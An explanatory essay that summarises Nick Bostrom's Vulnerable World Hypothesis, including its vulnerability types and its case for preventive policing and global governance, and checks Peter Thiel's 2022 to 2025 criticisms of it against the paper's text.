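# Peter Thiel's reading of Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis as a plan for totalitarian world government

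## What Bostrom argued in 2019

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for arguing that people may be living in a computer simulation and for *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of machines that outthink humans. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. Peter Thiel is an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. In 2019, Bostrom published a paper on how civilization might survive an invention capable of wrecking it. Thiel has attacked the paper since 2022 as a plan for totalitarian world government.

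### The urn and the hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest some shade of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, and notes that humanity cannot put a ball back.

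In 1945, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists his speech as an early version of the idea that Bostrom's paper later defined. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (VWH) holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi ...".

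That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
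3. Motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The order is anarchic both between states and within them, because no authority can compel great powers to cooperate and even a well-run state cannot prevent every murder.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well below extinction, but 15 percent of today's 8 billion people is still 1.2 billion deaths. By Bostrom's estimate, that is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 percent or less. He chose this threshold because he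 wanted to know when a harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He suggests that people who distrust state surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not try to prove it. But he thinks it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

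### "Easy nukes" and the other vulnerabilities

The paper's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and his silence would not have stopped them from finding it. A government could shut down physics departments, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. If it confiscated glass and batteries, scraps would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, electricity and glass disappear from daily life, and the authorities keep order through informants, police raids and harsh punishments that might include execution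 on the spot.

This is a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that residual. At exactly one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people in a world of 8 billion, and ten in a city of 10 million. Even if 19 out of 20 failed or changed their minds, the remaining 400 could each destroy a city without a leader or a common plan.

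Bostrom offers no data for the one-in-a-million figure. It is a guess about the variety of human character, and its importance depends on the weapon. At one in a hundred million, the world would hold only 80 such people, and the loss of 80 cities might fall short of the 15 percent threshold. But if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, one such person would be enough. Bostrom makes the same point about the effort an attack requires. If a semi-skilled team of five had to work for a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same work produced such a pathogen, civilization would probably end within a few years.

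The other types depend less, or not at all, on people with unusual motives. A Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike") arises when a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. During the Cold War, each superpower eventually hid enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would then have had reason to attack, if only for fear that the other was about to. In a footnote, he suggests a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real case, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

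In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the combined effect is devastating even if none of them is powerful. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

In a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), a technology by bad luck carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it because they expect it to do more good than harm. The name refers to the remote possibility that a physics experiment might convert the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter. Scientists have made smaller mistakes of this kind. Before the American hydrogen-bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, they calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form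 of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

### Four routes to stabilization

The truth of the hypothesis would not mean that civilization is doomed. Bostrom uses "stabilization" for any change to the default condition that keeps a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. He names four theoretical possibilities, a list that Thiel would later turn against him:

1. Restrict technological development.
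2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer holds a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom sees only limited promise in restricting technology. A general halt would require nearly all invention to stop everywhere. He considers that unrealistic, and he argues that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He sees more promise in selective restraint. Under what he calls differential technological development, societies slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defenses arrive before the weapons or soon after. His example of research to avoid is laser isotope separation, because a cheaper way of enriching uranium would make nuclear bombs easier to build. But this approach mostly delays the danger, and it does not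 solve cases in which destruction permanently keeps the advantage over defense.

Changing motives looks weak for a different reason. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a future technology would require, and he argues for treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 therefore helps only if the number required lies between those two figures. If every tenfold range from one person upward is equally likely, the risk falls by log 2 divided by log 8,000, or about 8 percent. If one person is enough, only reducing the residual to zero would work.

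Persuasion is more likely to work when there are few dangerous actors. Two nuclear powers as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little to fear even if either could safely strike first. In a Type-2b case, persuasion is again unlikely to work. Bostrom supposes that half the world's people might take a ruinous action to save as little as 1 percent of their income. If a great moral improvement raised that threshold to 2 percent, it would prevent disaster only where the private gain was between 1 and 2 percent of income.

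He also argues that narrower countermeasures fall short. Censorship cannot prevent rediscovery. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, and the threat of punishment does not deter everyone in the apocalyptic residual. A cautious developer achieves little if careless ones follow close behind.

Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects those alternatives only as general protection against whatever dangerous technologies may be invented, and he accepts several of them as partial help against particular dangers.

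### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean a state's capacity to stop almost any individual or small group before it carries out a highly illegal act. He illustrates an intensive form with a sketch of a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The device continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through an audio link or send a police unit or a drone. Citizens may take the device off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The sketch's safeguards include automatic blurring of intimate body parts and close monitoring of the officers.

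Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag". He explains in a footnote that he intended the name to sound Orwellian, as a reminder of "the full range of ways in which such a system could be applied". In another footnote, he presents the details only as an illustration.

Bostrom supposes, rather than estimates, that the system's price might fall to around US$140 per person per year. He states that continuously monitoring the entire world population would then take less than 1 percent of world GDP. This is true if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries, but narrowly false at market exchange rates. The world had 7.7 billion people in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Growing at a slower pace* (2019), so the total would be about $1.08 trillion a year. That is 0.8 percent of the price-adjusted world GDP of $133 trillion given in the World Bank's *The size of the world economy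 in 2019*, but 1.2 percent of the $87.9 trillion at market rates given in the World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2024). At market rates, the price would have to fall to about $114 for the claim to hold. The discrepancy is too small to undermine Bostrom's point that total surveillance may soon be affordable. He adds that a system that worked as advertised could even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime.

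Bostrom sees two ways such a system could become politically possible. Societies might drift into it as monitoring becomes cheaper and more convenient, or a visible threat might frighten states into a crash program to build it. He expects that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter to prevent another attack.

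### Why policing alone would not be enough

A state that controls everything within its borders can still start a war. If a technology made it safe to strike first, better domestic surveillance might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars in history have drawn on the power of modern states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Preventing such a strike would require an authority able to forbid every state to use the technology destructively, and to inspect them all.

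Some Type-1 cases also need global governance. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate monitoring would endanger all the others, even if it limited its monitoring out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and writes that other states "certainly would have ground for complaint". Worse global warming raises a related difficulty, because some states would prefer to leave emissions cuts to others.

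Global governance here means a reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between states. It does not require a world parliament, and Bostrom allows that one superpower could provide it if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. He does not require it to be fully legitimate. Bostrom and van der Merwe define global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity, or "singleton", in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version for general readers from 2021. This could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states. They take no position on which would be best.

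Bostrom concludes that with both capacities in place, the world would be safe from most vulnerabilities and could keep inventing. Some risk would remain, because a Type-0 accident can by definition happen even when the world's leading actors are perfectly coordinated.

### The argument about timing

Bostrom doubts that states would build the necessary powers in time if they waited until they could see a particular danger. His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war might destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by scrapping most of their warheads, but they achieved only limited disarmament. Such agreements take years to negotiate, and a country that has agreed may change its mind before the others agree.

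A surveillance system would also take many years to build, and there might be very little warning. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a result in *Science* and that, a week later, a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to respond. He therefore argues that, for some scenarios, the system would have to exist before the dangerous technology does.

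Bostrom suggests that states might develop the capability in advance and leave it largely unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

### What Bostrom concluded

The paper ends by arguing that the possibility of a black ball is a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, for stronger surveillance, stronger preventive policing and a global regime capable of decisive action. The weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom explicitly declines to judge whether these changes would be desirable all things considered. He says almost nothing about the arguments against them, which he considers already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he finds them weak. He took the same position at the TED conference in 2019. According to the transcript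 in Amara's *How civilization could destroy itself*, he made a point of mentioning the "massive risks" of both mass surveillance and global governance.

The reason also supports less than its wording might suggest. It favors a policing capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority of the population strongly condemns, and a governance capacity to prevent coordination failures that would devastate civilization, such as great-power wars and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. A power to make states cooperate on other matters would need a separate justification.

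Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to leave these large changes aside at first and start with the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear. Most of his examples come from biology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, require suppliers to know their customers, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A few closely monitored providers could synthesize DNA to order, so that laboratories no longer needed their own machines; at TED he spoke of four or five such places in the world. Bostrom warns that these measures would cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. He adds that anyone able to influence policing or global governance on a large scale should bear in mind that fundamental change in those areas "may be the only way" to gain general protection.

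## Thiel's first attacks on the paper, 2022 and 2023

Thiel once supported some of the people he now criticizes. In the 2000s he helped fund the Singularity Institute, a small organization that hoped to build friendly artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than any human. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thiel also drew on Bostrom's work before attacking another of his four-part lists in 2022. He closed *Zero to One*, his 2014 book about start-ups, with four possible patterns for humanity's future that he took from Bostrom: repeated collapse, a plateau, extinction, and a takeoff toward something much better.

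### The Stanford and Oxford talks

In November 2022, Thiel gave a talk called "The End of the Future" at Stanford University's Academic Freedom Conference, which was about restoring open debate in universities. He gave a similar talk in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. A machine transcript, which its maker called slightly inaccurate, almost certainly records the Stanford talk. In it, Thiel dates a post from April 2022 to "April of this year", and the contents match what a blogger called Danforth reported from Stanford in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech* (2023), a hostile review of both talks.

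At Oxford, Thiel argued for "anti-anti-anti-anti-classical liberalism", according to the student newspaper Cherwell's *Peter Thiel bashes “Greta and the autistic children’s crusade” at Oxford Union*. The name stands for a chain of replies, which Jerry Bowyer, an admirer of the speech, laid out in WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*. The chain starts with universities turning against the Western tradition and the humanities. Some people answer that this hardly matters, because science drives progress. Thiel replies that science has stalled. The next answer, which Thiel illustrated with Bostrom's paper, is that a halt may be a good thing, since technology could destroy the world. Thiel replies that any power strong enough to prevent such a disaster would be a greater threat than the disaster itself.

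Thiel's evidence of stagnation was that only computing has advanced much. He argued that people now use the word "tech" for computers and no longer for fusion or hypersonic flight. At Stanford he also mocked economists who count a better phone as a large gain in living standards. By their reasoning, he said, "grandma should be happy to eat cat food" because a new iPhone is flat.

Thiel blamed fear for much of the slowdown. At Oxford he said that universities had stalled because "science and technology are just too dangerous". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quoted this line in a reply for Vox, *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). According to Danforth, Thiel traced the fear to the 1960s and 1970s, when people began to link technology with the apocalypse. His example was the cult leader Charles Manson,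 who supposedly thought he could get away with murder because the world was about to end.

In *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference* (2022), the economics blog Marginal Revolution described the Stanford talk as Thiel's "concessions to Greta", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The description fits, because Thiel thought the fear had some basis. At Oxford he complained that Thunberg worried about too little, overlooking dangers such as viruses made in laboratories.

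His main example of the change in mood was MIRI. By about 2015, he said, its members no longer seemed to be working hard on AI, and the group had turned into something like a camp at Burning Man, the desert festival. He said they had gone from transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their natural limits, to Luddites. In the Oxford version, which New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes, he added that people in 2003 already had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power but still told a hopeful story about AI.

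As proof, Thiel read from an April 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker. Yudkowsky announced a "death with dignity" strategy because, he said, humanity would not solve the alignment problem of making an AI's goals agree with human ones. Thiel compared this to handing out poison at the People's Temple, the cult whose members died together in 1978. Danforth notes that the post may have been an April Fool's joke. Yet Thiel accepted much of Yudkowsky's premise. At Stanford he said that nobody could ever know whether a superhuman AI was aligned, and called this "a very deep problem" that people had avoided for 20 years.

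Thiel turned next to Bostrom's paper. A listener might put Yudkowsky's despair down to a "post-COVID mental breakdown", he said, but Bostrom had published in 2019, before the pandemic. Thiel said that people like Bostrom "have nothing to say" and are "just mouthpieces", and he compared them to the Mouth of Sauron, who speaks for the dark lord in *The Lord of the Rings*. He found them useful only because "they tell us exactly where the zeitgeist is". This went against the spirit of his own advice to the conference. According to the National Association of Scholars' *Stanford Academic Freedom Conference*, he urged the audience to "steelman" arguments, or answer them in their strongest form.

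Bostrom did not think his views were typical of the time, and wrote that his reason for strengthening policing and governance had played little part in recent debates. In a footnote, he described the prevailing ethos of science as the opposite of fearful, with researchers trying to pull every ball from the urn as fast as possible and show it to everyone. Belfield, who spends much of his time urging technologists to consider their responsibilities, also reported that he seldom encounters too much fear. One philosophy paper and one blog post are weak evidence of a civilization's mood. Thiel also dates the fear to the 1960s and 1970s, so a paper from 2019 could only be a symptom of it.

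Thiel ended the talks by claiming that the cure is worse than the disease. At Stanford, he quoted a verse from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which people say "Peace and security!" just before destruction overtakes them. At Oxford, he called the phrase the slogan of the Antichrist. Danforth objected that the verse is about people who reject God, not the Antichrist's program. Thiel did not develop the comparison at length until 2024.

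### Four possibilities read as a program

At Stanford, Thiel read out Bostrom's four routes to stabilization: restricting technology, changing motives, preventive policing and global governance. His wording in the transcript matches the paper's, but he introduced the four as joint requirements rather than options. Bostrom presents them as possibilities that "we can theoretically consider". Thiel called them a "four-part program" and told his audience, "You only need to do these four things". Bostrom finds only limited promise in the first two, and by the end of the paper he is arguing for the last two alone.

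The change also reverses Bostrom's view of invention. Bostrom wants the capacity for policing and governance so that a general halt to research isn't needed. In Thiel's version, the same world government also holds back technology, which makes the paper seem a much better example of planned stagnation than it is.

The Next Web (2019) read the list this way before Thiel did. In April 2019, months before the paper appeared in a journal, it printed the same four items, called them "terrifying" and introduced its summary of them with the words "all we need to do". Bostrom's own wording partly explains this reading. The second item sounds especially ominous when someone reads it aloud without the discussion that follows.

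Thiel is also right that the paper is wary of technology. Bostrom asks scientists to think twice before improving the machines that make DNA. He doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as houseplants that glow in the dark, justify giving more people tools that could also make a weapon. But these are objections to particular technologies, and Bostrom also calls for speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

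Thiel added two comments to the list. In one, he joked that the second item, on motives, sounded incompatible with diversity, at least diversity of ideas. But Bostrom is writing about what people want to do, such as destroy a city, not about their opinions. He considers whether people could become more peaceful or altruistic, and finds it hard to imagine that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide would greatly reduce the danger from lone destroyers. His practical example is the much smaller step of screening applicants more closely for jobs in certain biology laboratories.

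Bowyer's retelling turned the joke into a more serious charge. He wrote that Thiel quoted Bostrom as arguing for a system that would suppress the "proliferation of knowledge and opinions" and align everyone's goals. Bostrom does not propose this. He calls censorship of dangerous discoveries "at best a stopgap measure" and lists pressure to conform among the harms that total surveillance might cause.

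Thiel's other comment has more support in the paper. He said global governance would be no good if "one little island somewhere" were exempt. Bostrom says almost the same about a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, writing that it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to control its citizens closely enough. He makes a similar argument about severe global warming, where a global institution could compel every state to cut emissions. But there states would not need to watch individuals so closely, because emissions build up slowly, governments can punish polluters afterward, and a few who escape punishment do no great harm.

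Thiel also described Bostrom's answer to these dangers as "the precautionary principle, whatever that means". Under the usual forms of the principle, people should guard against a serious harm even before anyone has proved that it will occur. The term does not appear in the paper. Bostrom calls greater caution "a weak and limited strategy" and doubts in a footnote that people should be more cautious in general. He expects appeals for restraint to fail because a researcher who takes a risk may gain money or prestige from it while the whole world bears the danger.

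A resemblance remains, because Bostrom thinks some protective powers would have to exist before anyone could see the particular danger. A critic could fairly call that precautionary, although Bostrom allows other reasons to outweigh it.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about risks from AI, wrote that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" the paper. The comment is about the Oxford address, since it appears under *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*. Danforth says Thiel used the paper the same way in both talks. If he read the list at Oxford as he had at Stanford, he quoted the four items correctly but misrepresented what Bostrom was doing with them.

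### The replies at the time

Some of Thiel's critics thought he had conceded too much to Bostrom. One compared the choice to that of a cancer patient who may die of the disease or the chemotherapy. This critic argued that Thiel thinks the treatment is worse but does not offer a third option or show that science is less dangerous than Bostrom believes. Others could not tell whether Thiel thought superhuman AI was a real danger. He had called alignment a deep problem but did not say what anyone should do about it.

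The cancer comparison identifies a real gap in Thiel's argument, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy needs some idea of how likely each kind of death is, and Thiel offered no such estimate. Answering a question at Oxford, he did name a third course. He said that people must find "some way to get back to the future" without becoming Luddites, racing toward Armageddon or accepting "the totalitarian lockdown", but he didn't say how. The cancer comparison also makes Bostrom's position seem more extreme than it is, because it leaves out the narrower controls on biology that Bostrom suggested trying first.

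Thiel also predicted at Oxford that the Luddites would fail, because military competition would keep technology moving. This may help explain why he feared a world government more than he feared public anxiety about science. A world government would have no rivals, so nothing outside it could force it to change course.

One reader defended Thiel on different grounds, arguing that nobody can prove the next vaccine will not kill everyone 15 years later, and that the same is true of any new idea. If the possibility of an unknown catastrophe were enough to justify surveillance, it would justify surveillance of everything. The reader likened this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

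The criticism has some force, because Bostrom gives no probability for his hypothesis and it is hard to say what evidence would soon refute it. But he does offer more than a bare possibility. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make for reasons nobody chose, and tools for altering organisms are spreading to people with less training. The vaccine example works best against a policy of halting invention, which Bostrom also rejects.

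A more charitable reader suggested that Thiel was criticizing the culture around AI warnings rather than making a technical argument. The warnings could be largely accurate, in this reader's view, and Thiel could still have a point that people use dangers as a reason to stop instead of looking for a way through. Another reader found it ironic that both sides saw themselves as the underdog. People who worry about AI think they are resisting enormous economic pressure to build it, while Thiel thinks he is resisting a dominant culture that stifles progress.

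Belfield answered this cultural charge most fully in a March 2023 essay for Vox. He thought Thiel was blaming researchers like him for the stagnation of wages and technology since the 1970s. He agreed that many wages had stagnated, but put part of the blame on investors who had directed money and talent into online shopping, social media and surveillance. His examples were PayPal, Facebook and Palantir, the companies that made Thiel rich. Cherwell reported that Palantir, which Thiel chaired, was then the front-runner for a £360 million contract with England's health service, despite pressure from civil liberties groups worried about its record on mass surveillance.

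Belfield mainly argued that the same technology often both helps and harms. Nuclear physics produced both weapons and reliable low-carbon power. Biotechnology produced vaccines at record speed, but it also allows experiments that deliberately make diseases more dangerous. Because general acceleration would speed up both kinds of use, Belfield favored speeding up the protective uses relative to the harmful ones, which is close to Bostrom's differential technological development. He pointed to a fund that supports low-carbon concrete and steel, Alvea, a start-up working on faster vaccine production, and Anthropic's research on understanding and aligning AI.

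He added that markets would not be enough. Governments would have to raise safety standards in biological laboratories, test high-risk AI systems and keep agreements such as nuclear arms control treaties. Belfield thought that Thiel rejected such measures because he believed regulation makes things worse, and that Thiel was preparing to save himself instead. In 2015 Thiel had bought 193 acres in New Zealand, and in 2022 the authorities refused him permission to build a luxury lodge there.

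This is a good answer to the claim that people who study catastrophe simply want to stop technology, but a much weaker one to the claim that their remedies would be worse than the dangers. Belfield recommends moderate regulation, and few people would call laboratory inspections or arms treaties tyranny. But Bostrom had warned that such measures would cover only some dangers, and the larger powers he discussed next were what alarmed Thiel. Belfield mentions neither Bostrom's paper nor Thiel's fear of a world government, so he does not say what states should do about a weapon that ordinary regulation could not contain.

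## The paper in Thiel's Antichrist argument, 2024 to 2026

By early 2023 Thiel had said that any power strong enough to prevent a catastrophe would be worse than the catastrophe, but he had not explained how such a power might arise. He offered an explanation in an interview with Peter Robinson, which the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, recorded on October 8, 2024. He began with two old stories about the Antichrist and used Bostrom's paper as the modern example.

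### How fear could bring the Antichrist to power

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who appears before the end of the world. Thiel uses the word more loosely, for a type of ruler, a system or a final dictator. In his sense, Nero and Napoleon were types of the Antichrist and communism might be an Antichrist system, because each aimed to rule the world. He expects such a figure to imitate Christ and look like a great humanitarian, perhaps even an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

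The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published a short tale of the Antichrist in 1900, and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson followed a few years later with the novel *Lord of the World*. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world. Thiel admires the books but sees the same plot hole in each, because neither explains why everyone submits. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember a word of, and people surrender their souls.

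Thiel used the atomic bomb to fill the hole. Readers in 1900 could not imagine a weapon that might end civilization, as everyone could after 1945. A ruler could then talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to save people from it. Thiel again quoted "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan. He said there was nothing wrong with either, but that promising them would win a ruler far more power today than in 1750, because the alternative is now the destruction of everything.

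Robinson played part of a 1946 film about atomic energy whose message was "one world or none", then read from the Vulnerable World Hypothesis as a recent example of the same thinking. Thiel replied that "one world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon" are the same question in secular and religious language. He thinks the secular version allows only one acceptable answer, since nobody would choose "none", while the religious version encourages people to look for a third option because it makes both of the others sound bad.

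Bostrom is less confident than Thiel that fear can bring about a world government, at least before a disaster has happened. The Cold War supports his view, because decades of fear of nuclear war did not bring the superpowers close to a common government.

Thiel had given a partial answer on Joe Rogan's podcast two months before the Hoover interview. According to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he argued that the fear had shut down nuclear power instead. India's bomb in the mid-1970s showed how easily a country could turn reactor technology into weapons. In Thiel's account, governments could have openly reserved reactors for a few countries or set up a world authority to police all of them, but they chose to regulate the industry until new plants cost too much to build. On this view, fear first produces stagnation, and a world government remains possible later.

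He also conceded to Rogan that if weapons and aircraft had kept improving at the old pace, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here and the whole world would be blown up". That is close to Bostrom's premise. Thiel still thought that global governance of the computing power behind AI, a proposal he attributed to the RAND Corporation, sounded "even worse" than the dangers of AI.

### The case against a one-world state

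Thiel fears a world government mainly because nothing could check it. He cited Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and added, "There would be no outside left." He also compared a world state to the largest possible crowd. He said that Enlightenment thinkers trust the wisdom of crowds, but the Bible warns of the madness of crowds.

Robinson asked about Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor who favors large-scale government on Christian principles, provided that each problem goes to the smallest unit of government that can handle it. Thiel thought this condition would fail in practice. He argued that once people treat climate change or nuclear weapons as absolute dangers, the decisions must move to the highest level of government, and the city of Palo Alto will have no say.

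He also used taxes as an example. Americans who dislike their state's income tax can move to Texas or Florida, but nobody could leave a one-world state, so he expected its taxes to climb very high. He compared the result to "East Germany with no escape". This argument does not depend on religious belief. It also applies to Bostrom's proposals more directly than the talk of the Antichrist does, because a system that must cover every state leaves no refuge outside it.

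Thiel doubted that a world government would provide the safety it promised. In the biblical account, Armageddon still follows the Antichrist. His modern version was a "fantastic communist government" under which an AI still goes mad.

He then argued that people should worry about both dangers but far more about the Antichrist, "because no one's worried about it". Newspapers discuss nuclear war every day, he said, while anyone who brings up the Antichrist sounds like a visitor from another planet. Neglect can be a good reason to study a danger, but it does not make the danger likelier or worse. Thiel also exaggerates the neglect. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited in 2008, analyzed totalitarianism along with asteroids and nuclear war, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a 2025 book with a chapter on Bostrom.

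Thiel's third way is limited globalization. He does not want to end world trade, but he thinks governments have been far too confident that it will turn out well. He said trade treaties may be worthwhile if the negotiators do not believe in free trade and will fight over the details. As a warning, he cited Norman Angell's 1910 bestseller *The Great Illusion*. In his telling, the book claimed that commerce had made a world war impossible, four years before one began. He also wants work on dangerous technologies to continue, because he expects a society without growth to fight over a fixed amount of wealth and become more autocratic.

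None of this addresses the cases in which Bostrom thinks global governance is necessary. Tougher trade negotiators would not stop a laboratory in one careless country from releasing a pathogen that kills billions. Thiel could accept that risk in order to keep separate states, but he does not say so. When Robinson pressed him on what to do, he said the first step was to think very hard.

### Three statements about the paper

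The interview contains three statements about Bostrom's paper that can be compared with its text. Robinson, not Thiel, made the first. In the Hoover Institution's transcript, he appears to quote Bostrom as calling for effective global governance to meet "challenges such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". Bostrom wrote that problems of international coordination need effective global governance, and his sentence contains none of those examples. Robinson may have been adding his own explanation as he read, but listeners could not have known that. Another transcript, The Singju Post's *Apocalypse Now?* (2024), also has the examples inside the quotation marks.

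The additions do little harm by themselves, since Bostrom discusses nuclear weapons and pandemics elsewhere in the paper. Robinson's next remark is more misleading. He turned to Franklin Roosevelt's hopes for the United Nations as "a kind of world parliament", but a world parliament is only one of many forms that global governance in Bostrom's sense could take.

Thiel then said that Bostrom's argument leads to "extremely effective global policing", and that to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, someone would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Bostrom does describe surveillance this extensive, writing that the High-tech Panopticon could observe everything its users type. But it is Thiel who applies it to AI. Bostrom worried that developers would race to build superintelligence, and the remedy for a race is an agreement they cannot break. Watching every programmer would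 become necessary only if AI became something that one person could build at home and use to destroy a city.

The third statement is wrong. Thiel said that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views", because diverse views lead some scientists to develop things they shouldn't. At Stanford in 2022 he had joked about diversity while reading out Bostrom's four possibilities, and by 2024 he was including the joke in his account of what Bostrom wanted. But the possibility he joked about concerns people's motives, not their opinions, and Bostrom does not blame dangerous research on unusual views.

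### The charge of stopping science

In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit. Someone leaked recordings, which Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* summarizes. In the first lecture, Thiel said that the 21st-century Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In the second, he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science.

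This is Thiel's least accurate description of Bostrom, whose paper counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Wanting to regulate DNA synthesis machines does not mean wanting to stop science, though a critic could call the restrictions Bostrom suggests for biology too broad.

The three legionnaires also want different things. Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the most advanced AI, Thunberg campaigns for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and Bostrom makes a conditional argument about dangers that may not exist. Yudkowsky comes closest to Thiel's description because he wants states to enforce a halt together, though only in AI.

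Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) gives a milder account of what "legionnaire" means. In his reading, Thiel thinks these people are naive, not knowingly serving evil, and that a later tyrant could use the treaties and regulators they ask for. This version of the argument is much harder to dismiss, and it does not need the claim about stopping science. Bostrom had the same worry when he wrote about "turnkey totalitarianism".

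Bostrom's other work also conflicts with the picture of him as a Luddite. Ough describes his older argument about "astronomical waste", that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. But in the 2003 paper that made this argument, Bostrom also calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Thiel could fairly cite that figure as a sign of how much stagnation Bostrom might accept in principle. Even so, Bostrom treats the delay as a loss, justified only if it increases safety.

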